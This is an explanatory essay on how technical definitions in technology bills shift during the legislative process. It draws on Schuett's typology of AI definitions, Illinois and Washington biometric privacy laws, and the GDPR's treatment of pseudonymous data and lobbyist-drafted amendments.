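# How Technical Definitions in Technology Bills Change Between Introduction and Enactment

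## What a definition does in a law, and who changes it along the way

A statutory definition is a clause that sets the meaning of a word in a law. It determines the law's scope, meaning which products, data or companies its bans or licensing rules cover. Legislators can therefore change what a law does by rewriting a definition, without changing the law's duties or penalties. Since 2008, legislators in American states and the European Union have rewritten definitions in bills on fingerprints, personal data, social media and artificial intelligence (AI), often several times between introduction and enactment.

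Lawyers often illustrate scope with an imaginary rule, "No vehicles in the park." The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2018) lists hard cases for this rule, such as bicycles, baby strollers, golf carts, drones, an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor, and a Second World War truck on a pedestal. A council could settle most of them by defining "vehicle" as a machine with wheels and a motor. The rule would then cover golf carts but not bicycles. If the council later deleted "and a motor", it would broaden the definition to include bicycles. If it added "except ambulances", it would narrow the definition with an exclusion, a clause that removes something that fits the main wording.

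### Four ways to define a technology

The council could also have defined vehicles by their engine, top speed, purpose or weight. Drafters of technology laws face the same choice. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), later revised to cover the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, sorts definitions by technique, use and capability. Legislators have also defined technologies by thresholds, which this scheme leaves out.

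A definition by technique describes how engineers build a technology. Schuett's example is reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by rewarding it for good actions. The definition is easy to apply because developers know which techniques they used, but it goes out of date when they change methods. For example, a rule about petrol engines does not cover an electric golf cart, however fast it goes.

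A capability definition describes what a technology can do, regardless of how it works. Schuett's examples are the ability to sense and manipulate the physical world and the ability to make decisions without human involvement. Such a definition still applies when the underlying technique changes, but it can come to cover more products without being amended, as ordinary products gain abilities that were once rare. It may also be too broad from the start. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate physical objects, as Schuett points out, but hardly anyone wants the same safety rules for both.

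A definition by use covers a technology only when it is used for certain purposes. It might cover facial recognition used by police but not the same software used to sort holiday photographs. Lists of uses become outdated as people find new ones, which the law does not cover until legislators add them.

A threshold is a number above which a law applies, such as a company's revenue or the computing power used to train an AI model. Checking it takes little more than arithmetic, but the number stays fixed as technology and prices change. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and the price of computing halves every two years. A model just over the threshold that costs $100 million to train in the first year costs $25 million four years later, so the law begins to cover much smaller firms than legislators had in mind. Developers may also learn to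 get the same performance from less computing, in which case an equally powerful model falls outside the law. If the threshold is instead a dollar amount spent on training, the same model can fall below it as computing gets cheaper.

### Schuett's requirements, and his case against "AI"

Schuett set out six requirements for a legal definition and traced each to constitutional principle or good legislative practice. A definition should cover only what the law's aim gives reason to regulate, which in the EU follows from the principle of proportionality. It should also cover everything the aim gives reason to regulate, or the law will be ineffective. It should be precise enough to show whether a case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. Both of these requirements rest on the EU principle of legal certainty and on the American vagueness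 doctrine, under which a law is unconstitutional if ordinary people must guess at its meaning. The definition should be practicable, so that people can decide a case with little effort and only the information they normally have. Finally, it should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

He then scored existing definitions of AI, and definitions based on technique, use and capability, against these requirements. "Yes" in the table means that a definition meets the requirement.

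| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers nothing it need not | No | No | Yes | No |
| Misses nothing it should cover | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett argues that legislators should use the term "AI" to set a law's scope only if they can define it well, and that nobody has. Definitions based on achieving goals cover programs that play games but exclude a self-driving car that regulators should worry about, one that fails to recognise pedestrians and so does not achieve its goals. Many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself a disputed idea. Schuett proposes that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and combine elements, such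 as a use (facial recognition by the police) and a technique (supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples).

Schuett argues that "AI" is much vaguer than most of the imprecise words that courts already interpret in laws. Leaving the definition to judges would not solve the problem, because theirs would have to meet the same six requirements. He grants that lawyers trained, as he was, in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe favour definitions in statutes, while common-law lawyers are more used to definitions from courts.

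Schuett calls his scores subjective. Even by his scoring, every kind of definition misses cases it should cover, and combining elements makes this worse because a system can escape the rule by failing any one condition. For example, a police force that bought a face-matching system trained by a method other than the one in his sample rule would fall outside it. The EU kept "AI system" as its defined term, though Schuett considered the term an "empty shell" in the 2021 proposal because the annexes set the real scope.

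### The stages at which wording changes

In the United States, a member of Congress or of a state legislature files the bill, and the legislature publishes the introduced text. A committee then holds hearings and votes on changes in a session called a markup. The chair often proposes a complete replacement text, so a single vote can change a definition along with the rest of the bill. In Congress, the committee's report explains the amended text and is usually the first official document to give a reason for a new definition. In many states, that explanation comes from an analysis by legislative staff.

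On the floor, any member may try to change the wording, within limits the leadership sets. *Legislation and Perception*, a study of how congressional bills change, follows one bill through the Senate. Senators submitted 614 amendments to it but proposed only 24 on the floor. The House later replaced the bill's entire text. The *Congressional Record* prints the debate and the amendments, including many that never came to a vote. Those amendments are useful because they show what someone wanted and did not get.

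The second chamber repeats the process and may pass different wording. One chamber can then accept the other's version, the two can trade amendments, or a conference committee with members from both can write a compromise and publish it with a joint explanatory statement. Finally, the president or governor signs or vetoes the bill, often with a message giving reasons. A governor who threatens a veto can obtain changes before the bill arrives, and the only record of that bargain may be new wording late in the session. Legislators can amend a definition again the year after enactment.

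In the European Union, normally only the European Commission, its executive, can propose a law. The Commission publishes its text with an explanatory memorandum and, for important proposals, an assessment of the likely effects. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each settle on amendments. In Parliament, a lead member called the rapporteur drafts changes for a committee, whose text may then go to the full Parliament. In the Council, national officials prepare a common position for their ministers.

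Negotiators from the three institutions then meet behind closed doors in meetings called trilogues. They work from a table that sets the Commission's text beside Parliament's and the Council's, with a further column for the compromise. Lawyers who specialise in legal language tidy the result, Parliament and the Council adopt it, and the enacted text appears in the Official Journal. The proposal and the two positions are normally public, but the compromise column normally isn't while talks go on, although drafts leak. If a phrase appears in none of the three starting texts, a reader comparing versions can tell that it came out of the trilogues, but not who suggested it. The recitals, numbered explanatory paragraphs at the head of every EU law, sometimes help.

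### Who writes the words

Members of Congress seldom write a bill's definitions themselves. Much of the text comes from the Offices of the Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan lawyers turn requests from members and committees into bills. In *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting*, Shobe (2014) drew on his time in the House office and on interviews with its lawyers, with researchers and with committee staff. A request may arrive as a phone call, bullet points or a finished draft from a lobbyist. At the first meeting, counsel ask, among other things, whom or what the policy applies to.

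Counsel also press for definitions. They cite as a warning a Nebraska law that let parents leave a "child" at a hospital without being prosecuted. Legislators meant newborns but did not define the word, and parents came from around the country to leave children of all ages, including teenagers. By Shobe's count, Congress enacted 285 defined terms in 245 public laws in 1973 and 1,435 in 137 laws in 2009, up from about one per law to more than ten. He searched the statutes for words such as "mean" and "defin", so the figures are approximate, but the method does not explain so large a rise.

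Two interview studies examine this process. For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, Nourse and Schacter (2002) interviewed eighteen lawyers, sixteen on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee and two from the Senate's drafting office. They asked open questions, beginning with each person's most recent drafting job. They found that staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the laws, by methods that ranged from long committee work to last-minute drafting on the Senate floor. The interviewees valued clarity, but time pressure and the need for compromise made some ambiguity inevitable. They also valued lobbyists' information and thought that safeguards could deal with the risks. Few committees employ so many lawyers, so the findings may make drafting in the rest of Congress look better than it is.

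*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) reports a much broader study. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, the researchers asked the same 171 questions of 137 congressional staffers from both chambers, who worked for twenty-six committees and the two drafting offices. The sample was split almost evenly between the parties but was not random, because no list exists of the staffers who draft. More than half said that drafters rarely or never use dictionaries, though 46 respondents raised the importance of definition sections without being asked. More than 93 percent said that a word should keep one meaning throughout a law, but only 9 percent said that drafters often or always intend the same meaning across laws on unrelated subjects. A term borrowed from another statute may therefore not keep its original scope.

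Bressman and Gluck, in the second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, reported that the staff who help members settle policy are often not the staff who write the text. The staffers they asked estimated that 25 percent of first drafts come from the White House and federal agencies and 34 percent from outside groups and policy experts, as quoted in Sitaraman's *The Origins of Legislation* (2015). These estimates are impressions, not a count of bills, but they put more than half of first drafts outside Congress. Shobe later interviewed fifty-four agency staff and found that agencies also review the text of bills before enactment.

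People's views of lobbyists' drafts depend on their role in the process. The staff Shobe interviewed said that lobbyists, especially law firms, now submit complete drafts much more often than they used to. Committee staff treat a draft as a starting point and nearly always send it to counsel, who will speak to lobbyists only with a congressional staffer present. The staff generally thought lobbyists did more good than harm, because lobbyists know how a rule will affect their clients and have good reason to avoid unclear wording that those clients might have to litigate.

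A clear definition can still suit one company. In 2013 a House bill proposed to exempt broad categories of trades from a financial rule, and 70 of its 85 lines reflected recommendations from Citigroup, according to WAMC's public radio report *When Lobbyists Literally Write the Bill* (2013). Lawmakers copied two paragraphs almost word for word, only making two words plural. Journalists found this by text matching, or comparing the bill with the lobbyists' draft. Lee Drutman, a former banking policy staffer, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that congressional staff were stretched thin and that lobbyists supplied everything from co-sponsors to talking points.

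### Three causes of change

Definitions change for three main reasons. One is technical correction, which fixes a mismatch between the wording and the way things work without changing the law's aim. When members of Congress wanted to penalise imports of dog and cat fur, legislative counsel noticed that the draft would also penalise a family for bringing home the body of a pet that had died abroad. The law now excludes deceased personal pets, including stuffed ones, as long as nobody is trading in them. Shobe reports no lobbying for the exclusion, which does not benefit fur traders.

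An interest-group change happens because a company, trade association or campaign group wanted a different scope. The exemptions in the Citigroup draft are an example. Groups sometimes ask for words that don't change the scope. Staffers told Gluck and Bressman of adding "hospitals" to a text that already covered medical service providers, purely to satisfy stakeholders. But courts tend to assume that every word in a statute adds meaning, so a judge could conclude that "medical service providers", used alone in another section, excludes hospitals.

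Bargaining over wording lets legislators who disagree vote for the same text, and the wording they agree on is sometimes vague on purpose. Shobe gives the example of a 1995 law that required investors bringing securities lawsuits to state facts raising a "strong inference" that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. The phrase came from the case law of the federal appeals court in New York, and sponsors said on the floor that they were adopting that court's standard. But Republicans controlled the official statement accompanying the final text, which said that they did not intend to adopt the court's case law. President Clinton vetoed the bill because he suspected a stricter test, and Congress overrode him after sponsors repeated their assurances. Twelve years later the Supreme Court relied in part on the official statement and read the phrase strictly.

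Deliberate ambiguity of this kind is routine, as staffers told Nourse and Schacter almost unanimously. Asked why statutes contain ambiguities, 99 percent of the drafters in Gluck and Bressman's survey cited the need for consensus, but 93 percent also cited the complexity of the issue, 92 percent lack of time, and 91 percent a wish to leave decisions to agencies. A vague definition is thus weak evidence of a bargain, since a drafter who ran out of time can produce the same words. In a reply, Manning (2015) found the survey illuminating but denied that it justifies attributing an intention to Congress as a whole.

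An amendment can also have two causes. A company that asks for an exclusion may be right that the wording misdescribes its product, and may also gain from the change. Judging the cause therefore requires knowing not only who asked, but also whether the mismatch was real and whether the new wording went further than needed to fix it. Official explanations also need careful reading, because committee staff admitted to Shobe that they sometimes leave a phrase open and then write the committee report to steer judges towards their own interpretation.

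## Biometric identifiers: Illinois and Washington, 2008 to 2025

In 2008 Illinois became the first American state to regulate how companies collect biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a person's written consent first. People can sue companies that don't for at least $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. The act's definition of a biometric identifier includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs. Facebook and Google later offered tools that scanned the faces in users' photographs, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether the resulting data counts as a face scan or falls under the exclusion for photographs. Legislators in Washington state avoided this dispute in 2017 by excluding data generated from photographs.

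### How software turns a photograph into a face template

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each dot. Face recognition software searches the grid for a face and usually rotates and resizes it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. It then converts the face into a much shorter list of numbers, which engineers call a face template or faceprint.

Older programs built the list of numbers from measurements, such as the distance between the nose and the chin. *The Death of Plain Meaning* (Myers, 2025) describes this method. Newer programs use a neural network, and the individual numbers in their lists need not correspond to anything a person could point to on a face. Developers train the network until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the program calculates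 the distance between their lists and reports a match if it is below a cut-off.

Onfido uses photographs to check customers' identities for online businesses. According to a lawsuit that Myers discusses, a customer of the marketplace OfferUp uploaded pictures of his driving licence and himself, and Onfido's software scanned both faces, scored their similarity and stored the resulting faceprint.

A legislator could sensibly exclude photographs and still regulate the templates made from them. A photograph lets people recognise someone they already know, but a template lets a computer search for that person among millions of strangers, even after the company has deleted the picture. Most face scanning starts from an ordinary image, although some phones measure depth with infrared light. The steps for making a template are much the same whether the image comes from a live camera or an old photograph.

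### The Illinois bill, February to October 2008

Senator Terry Link filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) as SB 2400 on 14 February 2008. As filed, the bill covered "any indelible personal physical characteristic" that could uniquely identify people or place them at a particular location and time. It listed iris scans, fingerprints and "records of hand or facial geometry" only as examples, so the definition would also have covered the pattern of veins in a hand. It excluded writing samples, signatures and photographs. The bill applied to public agencies as well as companies.

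The Senate added exclusions for donated organs, tattoo descriptions, patient information and medical images such as X-rays to the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* before passing it 58 to 0 on 16 April. By then, the example about faces had expanded to "records or scans of hand geometry, facial geometry, or facial recognition".

Senators also narrowed a second term, "biometric information", which meant information based on an identifier and used to identify someone. They added a sentence saying it did not include information derived from "items or procedures" on the list of exclusions. They may have been thinking of hospitals, since they added the medical exclusions at the same time and "procedures" describes an X-ray better than a photograph. The sentence later became the basis of the main argument for leaving face templates out of the law.

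On 28 May a House committee replaced the whole text of the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2400* (2008) changed the open definition to a closed list: a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The new definition left out hand veins and "records" of facial geometry, and a stored template is more naturally a record than a scan. The committee also dropped "facial recognition", possibly as a technical correction, because facial recognition is something software does, not a feature of a person. The official record gives no reason for this cut or for dropping "records".

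The committee's other changes look more like bargaining. Senators had already written eight exceptions for public agencies. The House exempted agencies entirely and set up a 27-member committee to study them. It also excluded banks subject to a federal financial privacy law.

Two days later Representative Kathy Ryg, the House sponsor, offered a final amendment. In the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008), she described it as "a technical correction" and the removal of a clause on local governments' powers. The amendment also excluded contractors working for state and local agencies, which changed the bill's scope but followed from excluding the agencies themselves.

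Ryg then explained why the bill was urgent. Pay By Touch, which ran the largest fingerprint-scanning system in Illinois, had filed for bankruptcy and stopped its service in March, and a court had approved the sale of its database. Thousands of customers of stores such as Jewel-Osco did not know what would happen to their fingerprints and financial data. Ryg said she knew of no opposition, and no other member spoke. She did not mention faces or photographs, so the debate does not show what the House thought about templates.

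The House passed the bill 113 to 0. The Senate accepted the changes in July, and the governor signed the bill on 3 October, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008). The enacted *Biometric Information Privacy Act* kept the House committee's closed list word for word.

### The 2016 amendment

By 2016 the law had become expensive for companies that scanned faces in photographs. The photo-printing company Shutterfly settled a lawsuit in April. In May a judge refused to dismiss a class action over Facebook's tagging tool, which suggested names for people in users' photos, and Google faced a similar suit. Late that month Link, who had sponsored the 2008 Act, proposed an amendment to HB 6074, a bill about unclaimed property. The legislature was due to adjourn on 31 May, the day after Memorial Day.

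The amendment, which the Illinois General Assembly published with the old and new wording together, made four changes:

- It excluded "physical or digital photographs" instead of "photographs". Few people would have doubted that a digital photograph is a photograph, so this change did little by itself.
- It extended the exclusion of derived information from "biometric information" to "biometric identifier". A template made from a photograph could then be neither.
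- It defined a scan as data from "an in-person process" in which a detector or electronic beam passes over part of the body. Software that reads an uploaded picture meets neither condition.
- It added a finding that the changes were "declarative of existing law". Such a clause invites judges to treat an amendment as a restatement of what the law always meant, and therefore to apply it to lawsuits already under way.

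The amendment addressed a real ambiguity but went much further than a technical correction needed to. Its definition of a scan fits a machine that sweeps a sensor across a finger rather than a camera paired with software. "Scan of face geometry" would have stayed on the list of identifiers but covered very little. The new wording might also have excluded some iris scans because, as Myers notes, software can take an iris pattern from a high-resolution image.

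Chris Dore, a lawyer leading the class action against Facebook, blamed Facebook and Google for the amendment. *Tech Giants Allegedly Behind 11th Hour Push to Gut Face Recognition Law* (Roberts, 2016) reported his evidence that Facebook had hired a Chicago law firm known for lobbying. Dore admitted that this was circumstantial, and his clients stood to lose their case if the amendment passed. Facebook would neither confirm nor deny that it had helped to draft the text, but it thanked Link for trying to "clarify the scope" of his own Act. Google did not comment. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a public interest group, criticised the amendment as an "unnecessary loss of privacy".

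The amendment failed within days. According to Dore, it faltered at a committee hearing that Sunday. Link's office told Roberts only that the change was "on hold" for further study (*Push to Weaken Face Recognition Law Falls Short, For Now*, 2016). No public vote recorded who supported or opposed it.

It is clear from the text who would have gained, but not who wrote it. Later settlements showed how much money was at stake. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2024) reported that Facebook settled for $650 million and that Google settled a case over face grouping in Google Photos for $100 million.

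### Did the 2008 text already exclude templates?

If the Illinois law already excluded face scans made from photographs, Link's amendment was a clarification, as Facebook called it. In *Rivera v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, Google argued that because biometric information cannot come from anything on the law's list of exclusions, a biometric identifier cannot either. The court rejected that reading in 2017.

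Five years later, another federal judge in Illinois considered the question in *Sosa v. Onfido*, the OfferUp customer's lawsuit. The judge agreed with Onfido that photographs are not identifiers and that information derived from them is not "biometric information", but held that a faceprint could plausibly be a "scan of face geometry" and therefore an identifier. An Illinois state court had already reached the same result in a case against Clearview AI, which built its face database from pictures on public websites. That court reasoned that a face scan made from a photo is still a scan.

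Myers, who wrote her article as a law student, thinks these courts reached fair results by misreading the statute. The Act excludes photographs from identifiers, and its next definition excludes information derived from excluded items. She reads the second exclusion as covering everything software extracts from a picture. In her view, once the judge in *Onfido* accepted that the plain meaning excluded photographs, the analysis should have stopped and Onfido should have won. If that result was bad policy, she thinks the legislature should have fixed it, not the courts.

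The dispute is over whether the exclusion of derived information applies to identifiers. The exclusion refers only to "biometric information", which legislators had defined separately from "biometric identifier". Link's 2016 amendment added "biometric identifier" to the exclusion. That addition would have been unnecessary if Google's reading was right, though cautious drafters sometimes spell out what a law already means.

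Myers also cites a 2001 article to show that most face scans at that time came from photographs, and she infers that legislators who wanted to protect such scans in 2008 would have said so. The same fact seems to count more heavily against her, because a law that excluded everything derived from photographs would then have protected almost none of the face scans it listed.

She proposes adding "photographs and images that have the ability to generate" biometric data to the definitions. Almost any clear picture of a face can be used to generate such data, and the Act's definition of a private entity includes individuals. Read literally, her wording would require someone to get written consent before photographing a friend. A narrower fix would keep photographs excluded but explicitly include the templates made from them.

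### Later attempts in Illinois

In 2018 another bill, SB 3053, would have excluded companies that used biometric data only for purposes such as employment, fraud prevention or security, and companies that did not sell the data or otherwise profit from it. A company that made face templates for its own tagging tool could have claimed the second exclusion without any dispute about photographs. Privacy advocates again suspected that Facebook was involved, as the class action against it was still pending. Facebook said that it had taken no position on the bill and had not suggested wording or spoken to legislators about it. The bill did not become law.

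Employers had meanwhile become frequent defendants because of the fingerprint readers their staff used at work. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every repeated violation against the same person counted separately. The Illinois General Assembly responded with *SB2979* (2024), which limited each person to one recovery and updated the definition of "written release" so that an electronic signature counted as written consent. The bill was the first amendment since 2008 and became law on 2 August 2024, according to LegiScan. It did not change the definition of "biometric identifier".

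Other sponsors did try to change that term. *Illinois House Bill HB5635* (2024) would have redefined it and added definitions of a "biometric time clock" and "biometric lock". *HB2838* (2025) kept those terms and excluded data from clocks and locks that convert a person's identifier into a mathematical representation. Fingerprint readers normally do this, so the exclusion would cover most of the market. The plaintiffs suing Facebook had treated converting a face into numbers as the violation, whereas this bill would exempt data from clocks and locks because they perform that kind of conversion.

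Neither proposal has become law. The House sent HB 2838 back to its Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, a few weeks after a senator filed very similar changes in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3122* (2026). Another 2025 bill, SB 2051, would exempt companies that use vehicle safety technology, such as cameras that detect drowsy drivers. Myers opposes it because she expects one exemption to lead to others.

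### Washington's route to excluding photographs

Washington legislators tried several definitions before they passed a law. Representative Jeff Morris wrote the first in an amendment to *SHB 1094* (2015). Representative Mark Harmsworth replaced it in *ESHB 1094* (2016). The two then sponsored *House Bill 1493* (2017), which reused Harmsworth's definition.

| Version | What counted as an identifier | Exclusion | Template made from an uploaded photo |
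|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 amendment | A trait that allows automated recognition, including facial imaging used for automated identification | Photographs and video surveillance | Probably covered |
| 2016 amendment and 2017 bill as introduced | Measured data used to authenticate someone accessing a system or account | None for photographs | Covered only when used for access |
| Committee text, February 2017, later enacted | Measured data used to identify a specific person | Photographs, video and audio recordings, and data generated from them | Not covered |

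Washington's 2015 version distinguished pictures from the templates that software makes from them. The next version protected people who log in with a face or finger, but not people a company identifies in a crowd. The February 2017 committee text broadened the definition by removing that limit, but it also excluded photographs, recordings, and "data generated therefrom."

That exclusion followed a hearing on 31 January 2017, when only Morris and Harmsworth spoke for the bill. Three business groups, the technology trade association CompTIA, and the state's sheriffs and police chiefs spoke against it. The staff summary in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1493* (2017) notes that opponents asked to exempt "video surveillance and photos", but does not name who asked. Two weeks later the committee approved the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1493*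 (2017), with a wider exclusion than the one in that summary. The most likely explanation is therefore a change sought by interest groups. But the bill report does not link the words about generated data to any one witness, and the police had their own reasons to want video left out.

A busy legislator would not have learned of the photograph exclusion from the report. Its comparison of the two texts lists the committee's addition of "unique biological patterns" to the definition, but both the comparison and the summary of the new definition omit the exclusion. A Washington House Democrats release about Morris's measure listed facial recognition first among the ways to identify people biometrically.

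The exclusion also conflicts with the definition it qualifies. The law lists voiceprints as identifiers but excludes data generated from audio recordings, and software commonly makes voiceprints from such recordings. A company could argue that only a voiceprint taken from a live microphone counts. GeekWire reported that Representative Tana Senn voted against the bill because some technical definitions needed fine-tuning.

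CompTIA, the trade group TechNet and the Association of Washington Business all opposed the bill in the Senate, even though the industry had won the exclusion. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1493* (2017), opponents called "biological patterns or characteristics" ambiguous and asked for a rule that a company must have collected the identifier in person. Morris responded to the complaint about ambiguity by saying that an open definition would accommodate future technology.

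On 11 April, Senator Jamie Pedersen proposed an amendment to the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 1493* (2017) that would have limited the law to fingerprints, voiceprints, retinas and irises captured "in person". Link's amendment in Illinois had also required an in-person scan. The Senate rejected Pedersen's amendment and passed the bill the same day, 37 to 12.

Governor Jay Inslee signed the Washington bill on 16 May 2017. Lawyers at Hunton (2017) pointed out that its definition, unlike those in Illinois and Texas, does not mention face geometry. The law also covers less conduct than the Illinois Act, because it restricts adding identifiers to a database only when this is done for a "commercial purpose", which essentially means selling or disclosing them to others for unrelated marketing. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

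## Personal data in European law, 2012 to 2026

European Union law protects all "personal data", meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, whereas Illinois legislators wrote a closed list of biometric identifiers. Disputes about the scope of EU law are therefore usually about when a person counts as identifiable. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU enacted in 2016 and which took effect in May 2018, uses this definition and applies only to personal data. An organisation that uses such data needs a legal ground, such as consent, and must tell people what it does with their data. It risks fines of up to 4 percent of its annual turnover for violations.

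Many organisations hold records about people with the names removed. Members of the European Parliament tried to create lighter rules for these records in 2013, and the European Commission tried to take some such records out of the definition of personal data in 2025.

### A customer list with codes instead of names

Suppose a pharmacy chain keeps a list of its customers and what they buy. It replaces each name with a random code and stores the key, a table linking codes to names, in a separate file. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation. The chain then sends the coded list, without the key, to an analytics firm that studies which products sell together.

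For the pharmacy chain the list is still personal data, because an employee can look up 7KQ2 in the key. Lawyers have disagreed about whether it is also personal data for the analytics firm. On the "absolute" reading, the list is personal data for everyone as long as anyone can link it to names. On the "relative" reading, it is personal data for the firm only if the firm could identify the customers by means it is reasonably likely to use, including help it could realistically get from others.

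Under the relative reading, the answer depends on what else is in the list. If each row holds only a code and a few common products, the firm probably cannot find out who anyone is. If it also holds a date of birth and a postcode, a search of other records may be enough to identify someone. The firm does not always need a name, either. If 7KQ2 appears in the data for years, the firm can build a profile of that person's illnesses. If the code also matches a cookie in the person's browser, an advertiser can act on the profile.

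If the list is not personal data for the firm, the firm needs no legal basis to sell it or use it for a new purpose. If it is, the firm owes duties to customers whose names it may be unable to learn.

### The definition from 2012 to 2016

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Parliament adopted its version in March 2014, the Council agreed its own in June 2015, and the final law followed in April 2016. The table compares three of these texts. In the GDPR, "controller" means the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

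| | Commission proposal, 2012 | Parliament's text, 2014 | Enacted law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ability to identify counts | The controller's or anyone else's, stated in the definition | The controller's or anyone else's, stated in a recital | The controller's or another person's, stated in a recital |
| Examples of identifiers | Identification number, location data, online identifier | Name, identification number, location data, unique identifier | Name, identification number, location data, online identifier |
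| Cookies and internet addresses | Not necessarily personal data in all circumstances | Within the law unless they do not relate to an identifiable person | May be used to create profiles and identify people |
| Coded data | No separate term | "Pseudonymous data", a kind of personal data with some lighter treatment | "Pseudonymisation", a way of processing data that remains personal |

All three texts cover any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition in the 2012 proposal counted the means that "any other natural or legal person" could use to identify someone. Read literally, it makes the coded list personal data for the analytics firm, because the pharmacy chain can identify the customers. Parliament moved the test to a recital, and the final law kept it there. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, and this one counts only means that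 someone is "reasonably likely" to use. Judges therefore had room to choose the relative reading later.

### The attempt to create "pseudonymous data"

The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which lobbies for American companies in Brussels, wanted a separate term for coded data. Its draft defined pseudonymous data as personal data that by itself "cannot be attributed to a data subject without the use of additional data". *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, traces this wording into the Parliament's committees. In the legal affairs committee, Klaus-Heiner Lehne and Marielle Gallo, both of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), tabled it as amendments 108 and 109. Their text exactly matched that of the Chamber and of an association of internet providers.

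The British Conservative Sajjad Karim went further in amendment 111, adding a clause about data that could be attributed to a person only with a "disproportionate amount of time, expense and effort". Malcolm Harbour, another British Conservative, and Adam Bielan of Poland tabled the same addition in the internal market committee. The Open Rights Group objected that the term "disproportionate" was undefined, so a company could simply declare identification too difficult.

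The definition in amendments 108 and 109 would have had little effect without other clauses that set lighter duties for pseudonymous data, since it still treated that data as personal. Parliament's 2014 text included some of these clauses, among them a presumption that profiling based only on pseudonymous data did not significantly affect people's interests, which would have helped online advertisers. But the text left out the clause on disproportionate effort, and it counted data as pseudonymous only if the controller kept the additional information separately and protected it.

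The enacted law followed the Council in defining the process of pseudonymisation rather than a category of data. A recital states that coded data is information about an identifiable person if someone could attribute it to a person using additional information. The law dropped Parliament's presumption about profiling. Companies still benefit from pseudonymising data, because the law treats it as a security measure and as a factor in favour of reusing data for a new purpose. The law also kept the Chamber's core phrase almost unchanged, with "information" in place of "data", but gave coded data no exemption.

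### LobbyPlag

The public learned where amendments 108, 109 and 111 came from through LobbyPlag, a website that showed members' amendments beside lobbyists' papers and marked the matching passages. According to *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* (Hastings, 2013), some members had leaked the papers because they were alarmed by the pressure to weaken the bill.

Its early results covered dozens of amendments by 19 members, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints*. The Open Rights Group reported that lobbyists' wording appeared in 25.45 percent of Harbour's amendments, 23.64 percent of Karim's and 22.73 percent of those by Giles Chichester, a third British Conservative. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, counted 14 such amendments by Harbour and 10 by Chichester.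 Together with the percentages, those counts imply totals of 55 and 44 amendments. The figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, because one more match would have raised either man's share by about two points.

Amazon and eBay had supplied identical text that weakened the rules on consent, and Harbour tabled it word for word. Other passages came from the American Chamber of Commerce, the European Banking Federation, the consumer lenders' association Eurofinas, and DigitalEurope, whose members included Apple, Nokia and Samsung. Members of several parties, including liberals and a Swedish social democrat, tabled such passages.

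Harbour told Hastings that he had consulted consumer and government representatives and large and small businesses, and had tabled the amendments that he "considered were best able to improve the draft Regulation". His critics reported a possible conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing the *Sunday Times*, wrote that he was a director of the Digital Policy Alliance, whose members included IBM and Microsoft, and had left the directorship out of his declaration of interests.

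Opponents of the privacy campaigners also pointed out that pro-privacy members had copied text from groups they agreed with. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green member, answered that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and campaign groups far fewer. Marco Maas, who set up LobbyPlag, described less deliberate copying. He had asked a German member where a damaging change had come from, and the member had no idea.

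LobbyPlag could find only text that matched a paper it had. The Open Rights Group called the percentages partial because nobody knew where the remaining amendments came from. LobbyPlag could also miss a shared aim when the wording differed slightly. The Chamber and the banks wanted to change "shall" to "may" so that companies could choose whether to appoint a data protection officer, an employee who checks that a company follows the law. Karim and Harbour's amendment used "should", which had much the same effect. A match also does not show that a request succeeded, because LobbyPlag compared lobbyists' papers with members' proposals, and many amendments never reached the final law.

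### Whose requests reached the final law

*The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Helsinki, compares lobbyists' position papers with the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of the law and with the enacted text. Hildén also ran plagiarism-detection software on these documents.

Business groups dominated the consultations before 2012, but the Commission's proposal was closer to what civil society groups wanted. Members of Parliament were very receptive to business until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the agency's mass surveillance. Public concern then helped supporters of stronger rules but had little effect on the Council, which mostly sided with business and wanted to keep exceptions for governments. The final law resembled the Council's version more than Parliament's,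 and Hildén concluded that business interests prevailed in many instances.

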